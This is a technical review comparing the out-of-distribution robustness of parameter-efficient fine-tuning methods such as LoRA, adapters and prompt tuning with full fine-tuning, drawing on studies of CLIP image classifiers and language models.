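Wortsman and colleagues looked for a better way to fine-tune CLIP. CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with captions such as "a photo of a lemon", and the encoded captions can serve as its final layer. Fine-tuning can therefore start from a working zero-shot classifier instead of a model with a random final layer.

One study fine-tuned a CLIP model on ImageNet with different settings and measured its average out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy on five shifted test sets. After ten epochs, learning rates of 3 × 10⁻⁵ and 3 × 10⁻⁶ gave ImageNet accuracies only 0.3 points apart, but OOD accuracy differed by as much as 8 points. Raising the learning rate from 10⁻⁷ to 3 × 10⁻⁵ increased ImageNet accuracy by 5 points and reduced OOD accuracy by 8. Choosing the learning rate by ImageNet accuracy alone can therefore produce a much less robust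 model for a negligible gain on ImageNet.

Their remedy is weight interpolation, or WiSE-FT. If θ₀ contains the weights of the zero-shot model and θ₁ those of the fine-tuned model, the new model has the weights

θ(α) = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

where the mixing coefficient α runs from 0 to 1. Each weight is averaged separately, and the result is a single network that takes no longer to run than the original. An experimenter can try many values of α without training again.

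The table gives results for a larger CLIP model. The last column is calculated from the ImageNetV2 line of Andreassen and colleagues. The average covers ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | Average of five shifts | ρ on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6 | 70.5 | 89.0 | 77.7 | 73.4 | 5.8 |
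| Linear probing | 85.2 | 75.8 | 85.3 | 76.1 | 72.6 | 0.3 |
| Full fine-tuning | 86.2 | 76.8 | 79.8 | 65.4 | 68.6 | −0.1 |
| Linear probing, interpolated (α = 0.5) | 83.7 | 76.3 | 89.6 | 79.7 | 75.9 | 2.8 |
| Full fine-tuning, interpolated (α = 0.5) | 86.8 | 79.5 | 89.4 | 79.9 | 76.9 | 1.8 |

Interpolation raised the fully fine-tuned model's average OOD accuracy by 8.3 points and its ImageNet accuracy by 0.6. The interpolated linear probe has a higher ρ on ImageNetV2 than the interpolated full model but is less accurate on both ImageNet and ImageNetV2. Choosing the best α for each column would have added at most 0.5 points to the full model's average OOD accuracy.

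Wortsman and colleagues also tested six shifts outside this group. With α = 0.5, interpolation improved OOD accuracy over full fine-tuning by 1.7 points on CIFAR-10.1, 3.5 on satellite images, 6.2 on wildlife photographs and 23.2 on the YTBB-Robust videos. ID accuracy never fell by more than 0.3 points.

Averaging the weights of two neural networks usually produces a network with poor accuracy, because a network's output is not a linear function of its weights. Averaging the zero-shot and fine-tuned models apparently works because they share a starting point and fine-tuning stays in a region where accuracy remains high along the straight path between them. With linear probing, only the final layer differs between the two models, so averaging their weights is the same as averaging their outputs. Wortsman and colleagues found that the two models often make different mistakes. The zero-shot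 model is more confident on most of the shifted test sets and the fine-tuned model is more confident on ImageNet, so the average tends to agree with whichever is more reliable.

### Do training settings matter?

Andreassen and colleagues reported that effective robustness depended little on the learning rate, the loss function, or whether they trained the whole network or only its last layer. Wortsman and colleagues later found, however, that the learning rate could change out-of-distribution accuracy by several points.

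The two papers measure different things. Andreassen and colleagues plot ρ against ID accuracy over a whole run. If a lower learning rate only slows a network's progress along the same curve, the plot will not change, but runs with different learning rates will be at different points on the curve after ten epochs. Slower progress cannot easily explain why two CLIP models with nearly equal ID accuracy can differ by 8 points in OOD accuracy.

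Differences between the distribution shifts probably explain much of the rest. Andreassen and colleagues varied the learning rate on CIFAR-10, using one ImageNet-pretrained network and a replica of the CIFAR-10 test set. Their comparison of full and last-layer training also used CIFAR-10. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and included test sets much less like the fine-tuning data. For the larger model, linear probing and full fine-tuning differ by one point on ImageNetV2, but by 5.5 points on ImageNet-R and 10.7 on ImageNet-A.

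A study that tests PEFT only on ImageNetV2 or CIFAR-10.1 may therefore find little difference between methods. On a more distant shift, the result can depend heavily on the learning rate used for full fine-tuning.

### How full fine-tuning can distort pretrained features

In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) proposed a mechanism for how full fine-tuning can lower OOD accuracy. They compared full fine-tuning with linear probing on ten shifts, using CLIP and networks pretrained on unlabelled images. They also tested training only the final layer first, then fine-tuning the whole network from there.

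| Method | Average ID accuracy | Average OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Linear probing, then full fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

DomainNet accounts for a good part of linear probing's OOD advantage over full fine-tuning. Linear probing was 24.2 points better OOD on that dataset, and its ID accuracy was also higher. Without DomainNet, its average OOD advantage falls from 6.9 to 5.0 points. Full fine-tuning did better on the two replicas, CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2.

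The explanation starts with a simplified network, f(x) = vᵀBx, where the matrix B produces the features and the vector v is the final layer. Full fine-tuning changes B only in directions spanned by the training inputs. The features therefore change for inputs along those directions and stay the same for inputs perpendicular to them, although the same final layer must work for both.

In a small invented example of the problem, the correct output is x₁ + x₂, and pretraining has already found the right feature, so B = (1, 1). The final layer is a single number v that starts at zero, and every training input has x₂ = 0.

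1. Linear probing leaves B alone and raises v to 1. The model then predicts x₁ + x₂, which is right for every input.
2. Full fine-tuning changes v and b₁, the first entry of B, at the same time. The second entry stays at 1 because x₂ is always zero in training.
3. If the steps are very small, b₁² − v² keeps its initial value of 1. Training ends when v × b₁ = 1, which gives v ≈ 0.786 and b₁ ≈ 1.272.
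4. The fine-tuned model predicts x₁ + 0.786x₂. It makes no error on inputs like the training data, but its output is 21% too low for an input that varies only in x₂.

Stopping early doesn't help, because v rises steadily from 0 to 0.786 and so is closest to the correct value of 1 at the end of training. But if linear probing first sets v to 1, the training error is already zero and full fine-tuning changes nothing.

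The general proof follows the same idea. The features do not change in unfamiliar directions, meaning those absent from the training data, so the final layer must come close to the ideal one to do well on inputs there. It usually starts far away because its weights are random or zero. The updates to the final layer and the features are linked, so a large change in either brings a large change in the other, and the model then makes errors on familiar inputs. Full fine-tuning therefore has some OOD error throughout training, provided the pretrained features are good enough and the OOD data include unfamiliar directions. The error bound grows with the distance between the initial final layer and the ideal one.

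The theorem concerns regression with linear networks, but Kumar and colleagues tested some of its implications on deep networks. They selected the learning rate and stopping point using OOD test accuracy, which gives full fine-tuning an advantage it would not have in practice. Even so, its average OOD accuracy rose only to 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for linear probing. On a dataset of animal photographs, fine-tuning moved the features of ID images by an average of 0.0188 and those of OOD images by 0.0167. This agrees with the theory, but the difference is small. Linear probing before fine-tuning reduced both movements by a factor of more than 15.

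Full fine-tuning can have higher OOD accuracy than linear probing when the pretrained features are worse. With a weaker checkpoint on the same animal dataset, full fine-tuning reached 71% and linear probing 66%. A bad initial final layer cannot be the only cause of lost robustness, because average OOD accuracy fell from 73.4% to 68.6% even when Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP starting from its zero-shot final layer.

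On several shifts, linear probing reached OOD accuracies that ordinary full fine-tuning did not reach at any stage, so early stopping cannot explain its advantage. Frozen weights may not explain it either, because linear probing followed by full fine-tuning did better still, even though the second step trained every weight. When a PEFT method beats full fine-tuning from a random final layer, the advantage may therefore come from the method's starting point rather than its frozen weights.

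### A benchmark in which the learning rate decides the result

*Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* introduced ImageNet-RIB, a benchmark built from eight variants of ImageNet. An experimenter fine-tunes a model on one variant, tests it on the other seven, and repeats this for each variant. The score is the average change in OOD accuracy due to fine-tuning, a form of relative robustness, τ, with the pretrained model as the reference.

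The researchers at first used the same optimiser, stochastic gradient descent, with a learning rate of 0.001 for nearly all methods. In a revised version of the paper, they also tried full fine-tuning with AdamW, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight, at a learning rate of 0.00001. The table shows results for a CLIP network pretrained on LAION-2B and then trained on ImageNet before the experiment.

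| Method | Average change in OOD accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, original settings | −38.1 |
| Full fine-tuning, AdamW with low learning rate | −4.8 |
| Weight interpolation (α = 0.5), original settings | −21.6 |
| LoRA, original settings | −3.6 |
| Linear probing, original settings | −2.0 |

Under the original settings, LoRA appears to preserve 34.5 points of OOD accuracy that full fine-tuning loses. Better settings for full fine-tuning reduce this advantage to 1.2 points, and the fully fine-tuned model still fits 99.7% of its training data. With a lower learning rate but the same optimiser, OOD accuracy still fell sharply once the model had fitted the data. The results confirm, on a wider range of fine-tuning datasets, what Wortsman and colleagues found about training settings.

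LoRA, by contrast, learned little under the original settings. One ImageNet-trained network classified 38.0% of ImageNet-R correctly before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on those same images, it reached 41.8% with LoRA and 98.4% with full fine-tuning. A method that barely changes a model's answers will preserve its OOD accuracy but bring the user little benefit.

The paper also reports that the LAION-2B network's effective robustness (ρ) was −31.7 points for full fine-tuning and −0.3 for LoRA. Both values are negative partly because many classes in the OOD test sets are absent from the fine-tuning set. Even after correcting for ID accuracy, the two methods differed by more than 31 points. This correction does not account for the much better OOD accuracy that full fine-tuning might have reached with other settings.

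LoRA's advantage also depended on the model. For CLIP models that started from the zero-shot final layer, LoRA usually did worse than full fine-tuning. With a LAION-2B network the same size as the one in the table, the average loss was 52.5 points for LoRA and 37.4 for full fine-tuning under the original settings. Full fine-tuning with AdamW and the low learning rate reduced the average loss to 2.6 points. In a separate test, freezing the layer that had changed most during full fine-tuning of the network in the table increased its loss from 38.1 to 50.1 points, so training fewer weights does not always protect a model.

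### Tracing the full fine-tuning frontier

Because fitting less can raise the ρ of a pretrained model, a positive ρ does not show that a PEFT method is special. It has to be compared with the full fine-tuning frontier for the same checkpoint, which at an ID accuracy x is

F(x) = max acc_OOD(f), over all fully fine-tuned models f with acc_ID(f) = x

The models should cover different learning rates, optimisers, durations and amounts of regularisation. They should also include different starting points for the final layer, given the results of Kumar and colleagues. For a PEFT model g, the quantity of interest is

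acc_OOD(g) − F(acc_ID(g))

In practice, researchers estimate the frontier from a limited number of runs. Suppose a researcher fully fine-tunes a zero-shot model with 70% ID and 62% OOD accuracy, using three learning rates and saving checkpoints after one, three and ten epochs. In the invented results below, each cell gives ID accuracy, then OOD accuracy.

| Learning rate | 1 epoch | 3 epochs | 10 epochs |
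|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 76%, 63% | 79%, 63% | 81%, 62% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 80%, 62% | 83%, 61% | 85%, 58% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 78%, 55% | 82%, 53% | 84%, 50% |

The researcher traces the frontier by plotting all the points and joining the highest ones with straight lines, so that no point lies above them. Straight lines are reasonable because a user could reach any point on the line between two models by choosing at random, for each image, which model's prediction to use. None of the points from the highest learning rate are on the frontier, because other runs have better OOD accuracy at similar ID accuracy.

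Suppose that LoRA reaches 82% ID and 61% OOD accuracy, and that the full fine-tuning run with the highest ID accuracy reaches 85% and 58%. Suppose also that models trained from scratch give a baseline of 52% OOD accuracy at 82% ID and 56% at 85%. A researcher who compares only these two fine-tuned models will find that both measures favour LoRA, which has a τ of +3 points and a ρ of +9 points, compared with a ρ of +2 points for full fine-tuning.

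Comparing LoRA with the frontier reverses this conclusion. The neighbouring points on the frontier are 81% ID with 62% OOD accuracy and 83% ID with 61% OOD, so interpolating between them gives 61.5% OOD accuracy at 82% ID. LoRA is half a point below that, so full fine-tuning with a lower learning rate or fewer epochs could have done as well. If LoRA had reached 64% OOD accuracy at the same ID accuracy, it would have been 2.5 points above the frontier. That would be evidence of an advantage over full fine-tuning, provided the runs that define the frontier covered a wide enough range of settings.

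Weight interpolation should be plotted as a separate curve because it adds a step after fine-tuning. Wortsman and colleagues could not match its best results by varying any single training setting, and the only other method that matched them also averaged weights, but during training. A PEFT method might therefore beat the frontier for ordinary fine-tuning and still fall below the frontier for interpolated models. Many PEFT models can be interpolated too, so researchers should apply interpolation to both methods they compare or to neither.

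A frontier traced from many runs tends to be slightly too high, because it is made up of the highest-scoring runs, and some of those scored well on the OOD test images partly by chance. With 10,000 images, chance can shift a score by about a point, twice LoRA's half-point shortfall in the example. The researcher can reduce this bias by choosing the frontier runs with half of the OOD images and measuring their accuracy on the other half.

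## Are parameter-efficient methods more robust in language tasks?

Most of the evidence so far comes from image classifiers. For language models, the claim to test is from Lester and colleagues, who reported in 2021 that prompt tuning handles text from a new domain better than full fine-tuning does. Few later language studies compare fine-tuning methods while controlling for ID accuracy. The largest found no clear difference in robustness between PEFT and full fine-tuning, but it could have missed a small one.

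### The case for prompt tuning

Lester and colleagues adapted T5, a language model that writes its answers as text, to SQuAD by prompt tuning and by full fine-tuning. They selected checkpoints by their F1 on SQuAD, then tested them on six other question-answering datasets without further training. The table gives the average F1 over several runs.

| Test set | Source of the text | Full fine-tuning | Prompt tuning | Difference |
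|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (ID) | Wikipedia | 94.9 | 94.8 | −0.1 |
| TextbookQA | Textbooks | 54.3 | 66.8 | +12.5 |
| BioASQ | Medical articles | 77.9 | 79.1 | +1.2 |
| RACE | English exams | 59.8 | 60.7 | +0.9 |
| RE | Wikipedia | 88.4 | 88.8 | +0.4 |
| DuoRC | Film plots | 68.9 | 67.7 | −1.2 |
| DROP | Wikipedia | 68.9 | 67.1 | −1.8 |

The two methods have almost the same ID score, so the baseline cancels and the differences in the last column are very nearly differences in ρ. Prompt tuning is 2.0 points better on average over the six shifted datasets, but this advantage comes entirely from TextbookQA. Over the other five, the average difference is −0.1.

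The 12.5-point F1 gain on TextbookQA is probably not due to random variation between training runs, since the standard deviation between runs was only 3.7 points for full fine-tuning and 2.9 for prompt tuning. But on DROP, the difference is about as large as the standard deviations.

Lester and colleagues suggest that prompt tuning helps more when the domain changes more, and point out that DROP uses Wikipedia, as SQuAD does. The other datasets fit this explanation only loosely. Prompt tuning did worse on film plots, which are also a new domain, and slightly better on RE, which uses Wikipedia.

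A second experiment tested transfer between two paraphrase recognition tasks, QQP (questions from Quora) and MRPC (sentences from news articles). After training on QQP, prompt tuning reached 76.3% accuracy on MRPC and full fine-tuning reached 73.1%. After training on MRPC, prompt tuning scored 0.5 points higher than full fine-tuning in accuracy on QQP but 1.2 points lower in F1. Lester and colleagues give no ID scores for this experiment, so the 3.2-point gain on MRPC could reflect a difference in ID accuracy.

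Even the matched SQuAD comparison includes only one point on the full fine-tuning frontier. As with CLIP, a different learning rate for full fine-tuning might have raised F1 on TextbookQA while leaving it almost unchanged on SQuAD.

### A test with more than 350 models

Awadalla and colleagues tested the broader idea in 2022 on more than 350 question-answering models with 11 million to 175 billion parameters. SQuAD was again the ID dataset. The 15 OOD datasets included all six in the table above, along with datasets of news articles, Reddit posts, Amazon reviews and trivia questions. Awadalla and colleagues averaged F1 over these 15 datasets and fitted the baseline to fully fine-tuned models on the logit scale.

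The models produced answers in two ways. Span prediction adds a new output layer that marks where in the passage the answer begins and ends. Prompt fine-tuning adds no layer and trains the model to write the answer. It differs from prompt tuning because it can change all the model's weights.

The PEFT methods were LoRA, prefix tuning, the adapter designed by Houlsby and colleagues, and a later adapter variant. With either way of producing an answer, models trained by these methods did not differ noticeably in robustness from fully fine-tuned models. PEFT models with lower F1 on SQuAD therefore also had lower OOD scores, by about as much as the line predicts.

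Models with different architectures also fell on the same line when they used span prediction, and ρ was not strongly related to size among BERT and GPT-2 models. Two training methods designed to improve robustness, RXF and FreeLB, did not noticeably raise ρ. Because such different models share a line, a baseline that pools them should be a reasonable substitute here for fully fine-tuning each PEFT model's own checkpoint.

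### What the test could have missed

Awadalla and colleagues present their evidence on PEFT as a scatter plot, without an average ρ for each method or a confidence interval. We therefore can't conclude from "no noticeable difference" that any difference is smaller than, say, one point.

An effect like the one on TextbookQA could easily go unnoticed in such a plot, because a gain of 12.5 points on one dataset out of 15 raises the average by 0.8 points. The average rises by the same amount if we include the other five differences that Lester and colleagues measured and assume no effect on the remaining nine datasets. The two studies are therefore compatible. Awadalla and colleagues also plotted each dataset separately and saw similar trends on most of them, but their PEFT methods did not include prompt tuning, so they did not repeat the TextbookQA comparison.

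The 15 datasets contain about 95,000 questions. If the answers were independent, sampling error would give a model's average F1 a 95% margin of at most half a point, so the number of questions is not the main limit. Variation between training runs is harder to judge, because each fully trained model had only one run. Awadalla and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large, a relative of BERT, six times with different data orders and initial output layers, and found negligible differences in ρ. This suggests that full fine-tuning varies little between runs, but it does not show how much PEFT runs vary.

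The methods also had different training budgets.

| Output | Full fine-tuning | PEFT |
|---|---|---|
| Span prediction | 2 epochs | 15 epochs |
| Prompt fine-tuning | 2 or 5 epochs, depending on the architecture | 10 epochs |

For span prediction, the learning rate was 3 × 10⁻⁵ for full fine-tuning and 10⁻⁴ for PEFT. The PEFT models were the checkpoints with the best F1 on validation data. Using different learning rates can be fair, since the best one for LoRA is usually higher than for full fine-tuning. But if ρ shrinks during training, as it does in image models, 15 epochs may have removed an advantage that the PEFT models had earlier. Full fine-tuning might also have had that advantage earlier. The result therefore applies to finished models and does not compare PEFT with the full fine-tuning frontier.

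### Models with little or no training on the task

Zero-shot models in this study were well above the line, as were models using in-context learning, where the input includes a few solved examples and the weights stay unchanged. The best fully fine-tuned model had about the same average OOD score as the best in-context model, although it scored more than 10 points higher on SQuAD.

Prefix tuning also leaves the pretrained weights unchanged, but it was not as robust. A trained prefix can still fit patterns specific to SQuAD, while a zero-shot model has no SQuAD examples to fit and an in-context model has only one or four.

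Another experiment supports this explanation. Awadalla and colleagues fine-tuned GPT models to write answers, using 16 to 1,024 examples. As the number of examples grew, F1 on SQuAD rose but ρ fell. The comparison is within each model, so differences in size or pretraining cannot explain the decline.

However, model size could explain part of the advantage of in-context learning. Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) objected in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* that earlier studies had compared very large in-context models with much smaller fine-tuned ones. They used the same OPT language models, with 125 million to 30 billion parameters, for both methods and gave each method 16 examples. The ID task was RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, and the OOD test was HANS, on which models that judge by shared words do poorly.

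Fine-tuned models were on average 11 points more accurate on HANS than in-context models at 13 billion parameters, but 2 points less accurate at 30 billion. Accuracy on RTE was similar for the two methods. These results weaken the case that in-context learning is more robust in general, but they do not overturn the result on question answering, which came from a different task with far more training data.

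Mosbach and colleagues also compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on the 16 RTE examples and found very similar performance on both RTE and HANS. They selected each run's checkpoint by its accuracy on HANS, so they compared the two methods at their most robust checkpoints, which a user without labelled OOD data could not identify.

### Gains that come from the output layer

Awadalla and colleagues found that prompt fine-tuning gave higher ρ than span prediction. The way a model produces its answer therefore mattered more than whether training changed all its weights. Anyone who compares a LoRA model that writes its answer with a fully fine-tuned model that has a new output layer could mistake an effect of the output layer for an effect of LoRA.

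*Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust* (2023) found a similar effect under a synthetic shift. The researchers trained RoBERTa-base on different fractions of a question-answering dataset, either with a new output layer or with prompts. At the same accuracy on unaltered inputs, the prompted models were more accurate on inputs changed to mislead them.

In *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?*, Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) examined how long this kind of advantage lasts. They trained models on subsets of different sizes, tuned the settings separately for each size, and plotted OOD against ID performance. They then joined the points into a curve for each method, which let them compare methods at any ID score the curves shared.

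The study covered 14 datasets in three tasks: sentence inference, sentiment analysis and question answering. For BERT-base, prompt fine-tuning improved average robustness on the first two tasks when training data was scarce, but its advantage over fine-tuning with a new output layer had essentially disappeared by about 1,000 examples for inference and 130 for sentiment. Even with few examples, prompts did not help a model trained on MNLI when the test set was SNLI, another inference dataset.

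Zero-shot models were on or below the curve for prompt fine-tuning, even though they had not trained on any ID examples. In question answering, by contrast, Awadalla and colleagues found zero-shot models well above the line. Using a larger model improved average robustness in sentiment analysis but hardly changed it in inference or question answering.

Liu and colleagues left PEFT for future work, but their results show that a finding on question answering may not hold for other language tasks. One of their sentiment comparisons also shows that the result for a particular pair of datasets can be the opposite of the average trend. Larger models trained on SST-2, which contains single sentences, were less robust on IMDb reviews, which are paragraphs, because they had improved on short texts but not on long ones.

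### Spurious correlations in text

CivilComments tests Lester and colleagues' argument about misleading cues more directly than most question-answering datasets, because its training labels correlate with the group of people a comment mentions. Teney and colleagues used it to train BERT-tiny, a very small version of BERT, to recognise toxic comments. They measured OOD performance as accuracy on the combination of group and label where the model did worst.

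With linear probing, the checkpoint with the best ID performance also came close to the best OOD performance. With full fine-tuning, ID and OOD performance usually peaked at different epochs and then declined, so choosing a checkpoint by ID performance could sacrifice more OOD accuracy. Training fewer weights therefore made choosing a checkpoint less risky. However, linear probing may not beat a full fine-tuning run stopped at the right epoch, and the experiment did not include LoRA or adapters.

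### A controlled comparison of LoRA from 2026

Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, compared LoRA and full fine-tuning with many more training runs per model. They used an encoder and a decoder, each with 400 million parameters and pretrained on the same data. The task was to classify a user's request to a chatbot as safe or unsafe. Most models had 15 runs with different random seeds, and the two that also learned to give a reason had nine.

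Aegis 2.0, a set of labelled requests, provided the training data and the ID test. The OOD tests were WildJailbreak, ToxicChat and OR-Bench. WildJailbreak contains synthetic requests, including attempts to evade safety rules. ToxicChat contains requests from real users, and OR-Bench contains harmful requests and harmless ones that look harmful. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on safe and unsafe requests. For OR-Bench, this is calculated from the shares of harmless and harmful requests that each model flagged.

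| Network and output | Method | Aegis 2.0 (ID) | WildJailbreak | ToxicChat | OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, new output layer | LoRA | 82.6 | 63.8 | 79.1 | 75.6 |
| Encoder, new output layer | Full | 84.6 | 69.6 | 82.4 | 82.8 |
| Decoder, new output layer | LoRA | 78.0 | 54.5 | 75.4 | 58.4 |
| Decoder, new output layer | Full | 80.8 | 56.5 | 77.1 | 59.6 |
| Decoder, written verdict | LoRA | 78.7 | 55.7 | 76.8 | 57.9 |
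| Decoder, written verdict | Full | 81.3 | 57.7 | 77.8 | 64.1 |
| Decoder, verdict and reason | LoRA | 82.7 | 69.0 | 84.5 | 79.7 |
| Decoder, verdict and reason | Full | 82.6 | 68.7 | 86.3 | 79.4 |

The last two rows come close to a matched-accuracy comparison. LoRA is 0.3 points better on WildJailbreak and OR-Bench and 1.8 points worse on ToxicChat, so there is no sign of a general advantage. On OR-Bench, LoRA flagged fewer of the harmless requests (29.1% against 34.2%) but also fewer of the harmful ones (88.4% against 93.0%), so its balanced accuracy is nearly the same. The share of harmless requests flagged also varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of up to 18 points for some models.

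In the other three pairs, LoRA has lower ID accuracy and does worse on every OOD test. Comparing only the drops from ID to OOD would still make LoRA look more robust in some cases. For example, from Aegis 2.0 to ToxicChat, the decoder with a written verdict loses 1.9 points with LoRA and 3.5 with full fine-tuning, although LoRA is less accurate on both datasets.

At least part of LoRA's lower ID accuracy came from its learning rate. When Alderete and colleagues chose each method's learning rate on the encoder with the same search, LoRA reached 84.4% on Aegis 2.0 and full fine-tuning reached 84.1%. They had decided before the runs to treat the methods as equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lay within ±2 percentage points, and it did. Unlike the scatter plot from Awadalla and colleagues, an equivalence test can support the claim that two methods do not differ meaningfully.

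One synthetic shift favoured LoRA, but only on the decoder. Putting the requests in capital letters moved LoRA from 2.8 points behind full fine-tuning to 2.9 points ahead. On the encoder, the same change increased full fine-tuning's lead by 4.2 points, so capitalisation does not seem to favour LoRA in general.

These networks are about the size of RoBERTa-Large, a 2019 model, and the study covers a single classification task and does not fit a baseline line. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the test of Awadalla and colleagues on a similar scale with current large language models. Research on whether LoRA preserves skills unrelated to the fine-tuning task is not a substitute, because it measures performance on different tasks rather than on shifted data for the same task.

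## Are parameter-efficient methods more robust in image classification?

Results differ across studies of image classifiers. When Mai and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, PEFT methods were 12 to 14 points more accurate than full fine-tuning on shifted images, with almost the same ID accuracy. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, which used a network pretrained on labelled images, full fine-tuning had the highest OOD accuracy and most PEFT methods came close. The result depends on the pretrained network, the test images and the training settings. Even on CLIP, full fine-tuning outperforms PEFT when both use weight interpolation.

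### A 14-point gap at the same ID accuracy

Mai and colleagues started from CLIP ViT-B/16, whose image encoder has about 86 million weights. They used 100 training images from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and built the final layer from encoded captions, so training began with a working zero-shot classifier. Each method trained this final layer and its own selection of encoder weights. The OOD score is the average accuracy on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A.

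| Method | What it trains in the encoder | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | OOD lead over full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | All weights | 75.0 | 42.5 | – |
| BitFit | Bias terms | 75.3 | 55.4 | 12.9 |
| LayerNorm | Normalisation layers | 74.8 | 55.9 | 13.4 |
| Houlsby adapter | Small layers placed after existing ones | 75.0 | 56.9 | 14.4 |
| AdaptFormer | Small layers alongside existing ones | 75.6 | 56.1 | 13.6 |
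| RepAdapter | Small linear layers that can be merged into the network | 76.5 | 56.2 | 13.7 |
| Convpass | Small layers that include a convolution | 76.3 | 54.7 | 12.2 |
| LoRA | Low-rank corrections | 76.6 | 55.9 | 13.4 |
| FacT | Low-rank corrections with factors shared across layers | 74.7 | 56.1 | 13.6 |

The Houlsby adapter has the same ID accuracy as full fine-tuning, and therefore the same baseline, so the whole 14.4-point gap is a difference in ρ. LayerNorm and FacT are slightly less accurate than full fine-tuning on ImageNet but still lead it by more than 13 points on the shifted images. Lower ID accuracy along a shared line therefore cannot explain the gap, although it could for the PEFT models in the question-answering study of Awadalla and colleagues.

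The PEFT methods differ from one another by at most 2.2 points in OOD accuracy. Mai and colleagues report one score per method, without the variation between runs, so the order of the methods in the table means little.

On a separate benchmark with 1,000 training images per task, PEFT methods with similar accuracy gave different answers on about 20% of the test images in two tasks and about 35% in a third. Mania and Sra's explanation of the line assumes that models make nested mistakes, and this much disagreement makes that assumption less safe for fine-tuned models.

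The gap comes mostly from accuracy that full fine-tuning lost. *Efficient and Versatile Robust Fine-Tuning of Zero-shot Models* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2024) reports that the same CLIP network has zero-shot accuracy of 68.3% on ImageNet and 61.9%, 77.6%, 48.3% and 50.1% on the four shifts, which average 59.5%. Full fine-tuning raised ID accuracy by 6.7 points but lowered the OOD average by 17.0 points. The Houlsby adapter made the same ID gain and lowered the OOD average by only 2.6 points. None of the PEFT methods matched the zero-shot model's OOD average, so they preserved most of CLIP's robustness but did not add to it.

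### How carefully was full fine-tuning tuned?

Mai and colleagues searched over learning rate and weight decay on their 1,000-image benchmark, but they report no such search for the robustness experiment, where they give a single learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ and a single weight decay. The table therefore contains only one point on the full fine-tuning frontier.

Wortsman and colleagues also found this learning rate harmful on CLIP, where a rate ten times lower gave up to 8 points more OOD accuracy. A gain of that size would close more than half of the 14.4-point gap. The gain might be larger or smaller here, since they trained on all of ImageNet and averaged over five shifts.

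Other results also suggest that 42.5% is unusually low for full fine-tuning. Kim and colleagues list a fully fine-tuned version of the same network, trained on all of ImageNet, with 80.7% ID accuracy and an average of 53.7% on the same four shifts. That is 5.7 points higher ID and 11.2 points higher OOD than the model of Mai and colleagues. The larger training set and the training settings probably each explain some of the difference, but we can't separate their effects using these two papers.

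Using the same learning rate for every method would not make the comparison fair either. On their 1,000-image benchmark, Mai and colleagues searched learning rates from 0.001 to 0.01. If they trained the PEFT modules at 3 × 10⁻⁵ in the robustness experiment, that was about 33 times lower than the lowest rate in their earlier search. In that case, PEFT may have stayed close to the pretrained network partly because its updates were small.

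### With weight interpolation, full fine-tuning moves ahead

Mai and colleagues also applied weight interpolation to both kinds of model. For LoRA, averaging the pretrained and fine-tuned weights is the same as shrinking the correction:

(1 − α)W₀ + α(W₀ + BA) = W₀ + αBA

For adapters, they multiplied the output of the added layers by α. They also interpolated the final layer.

Interpolation improved both ID and OOD accuracy for the PEFT methods, but it helped full fine-tuning more. In the paper's plots, the interpolated fully fine-tuned model reaches higher ID and OOD accuracy than the PEFT models, whether or not they are interpolated.

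This result shows that the robustness CLIP lost during full fine-tuning was recoverable. Moving the weights partway back to their pretrained values restored the lost OOD accuracy while keeping what the model had learned about ImageNet. For this checkpoint and training set, full fine-tuning with interpolation can therefore reach any combination of ID and OOD accuracy that PEFT can.

The comparison with interpolated models does not show that PEFT merely matches an earlier stage of full fine-tuning, because those models lie on a straight line between the first and last weights, and training does not generally follow that line. To find out whether PEFT beats ordinary full fine-tuning, Mai and colleagues would have needed several learning rates and several checkpoints from each run. Two of the three possible explanations for PEFT's smaller drop therefore remain open. PEFT may stop earlier on the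 same path, or it may have a real advantage over ordinary full fine-tuning.

Interpolation does not always help. *Directional Gradient Projection for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models* (2025) fine-tuned PaliGemma, a 3-billion-parameter model, with LoRA to answer questions about images. Ordinary fine-tuning did not lower OOD accuracy on this task, and interpolation made both ID and OOD results worse. When the pretrained model has no advantage on the shifted data, moving back towards it can recover little accuracy. The ranking of methods on CLIP may therefore not hold for such tasks.

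### A comparison in which full fine-tuning did best

*On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* compared full fine-tuning, linear probing and five PEFT methods: BitFit, LoRA, an adapter, Compacter and (IA)³. Compacter is an adapter with fewer parameters, and (IA)³ learns factors that rescale the network's internal values. Every method started from a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a set of 14 million labelled images.

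The OOD experiment used DomainNet, which contains clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, real photographs and sketches of the same classes. The researchers fine-tuned on each of these six domains in turn and tested on the other five. They measured accuracy at intervals throughout training.

OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy and then levelled off below it. Both fell slightly after training converged, which the researchers attribute to ordinary overfitting. At its peak, OOD accuracy averaged 73% ± 2 for full fine-tuning and 61% ± 5 for linear probing, where the ± values apparently show the spread over training domains. The PEFT methods were close to one another and to full fine-tuning.

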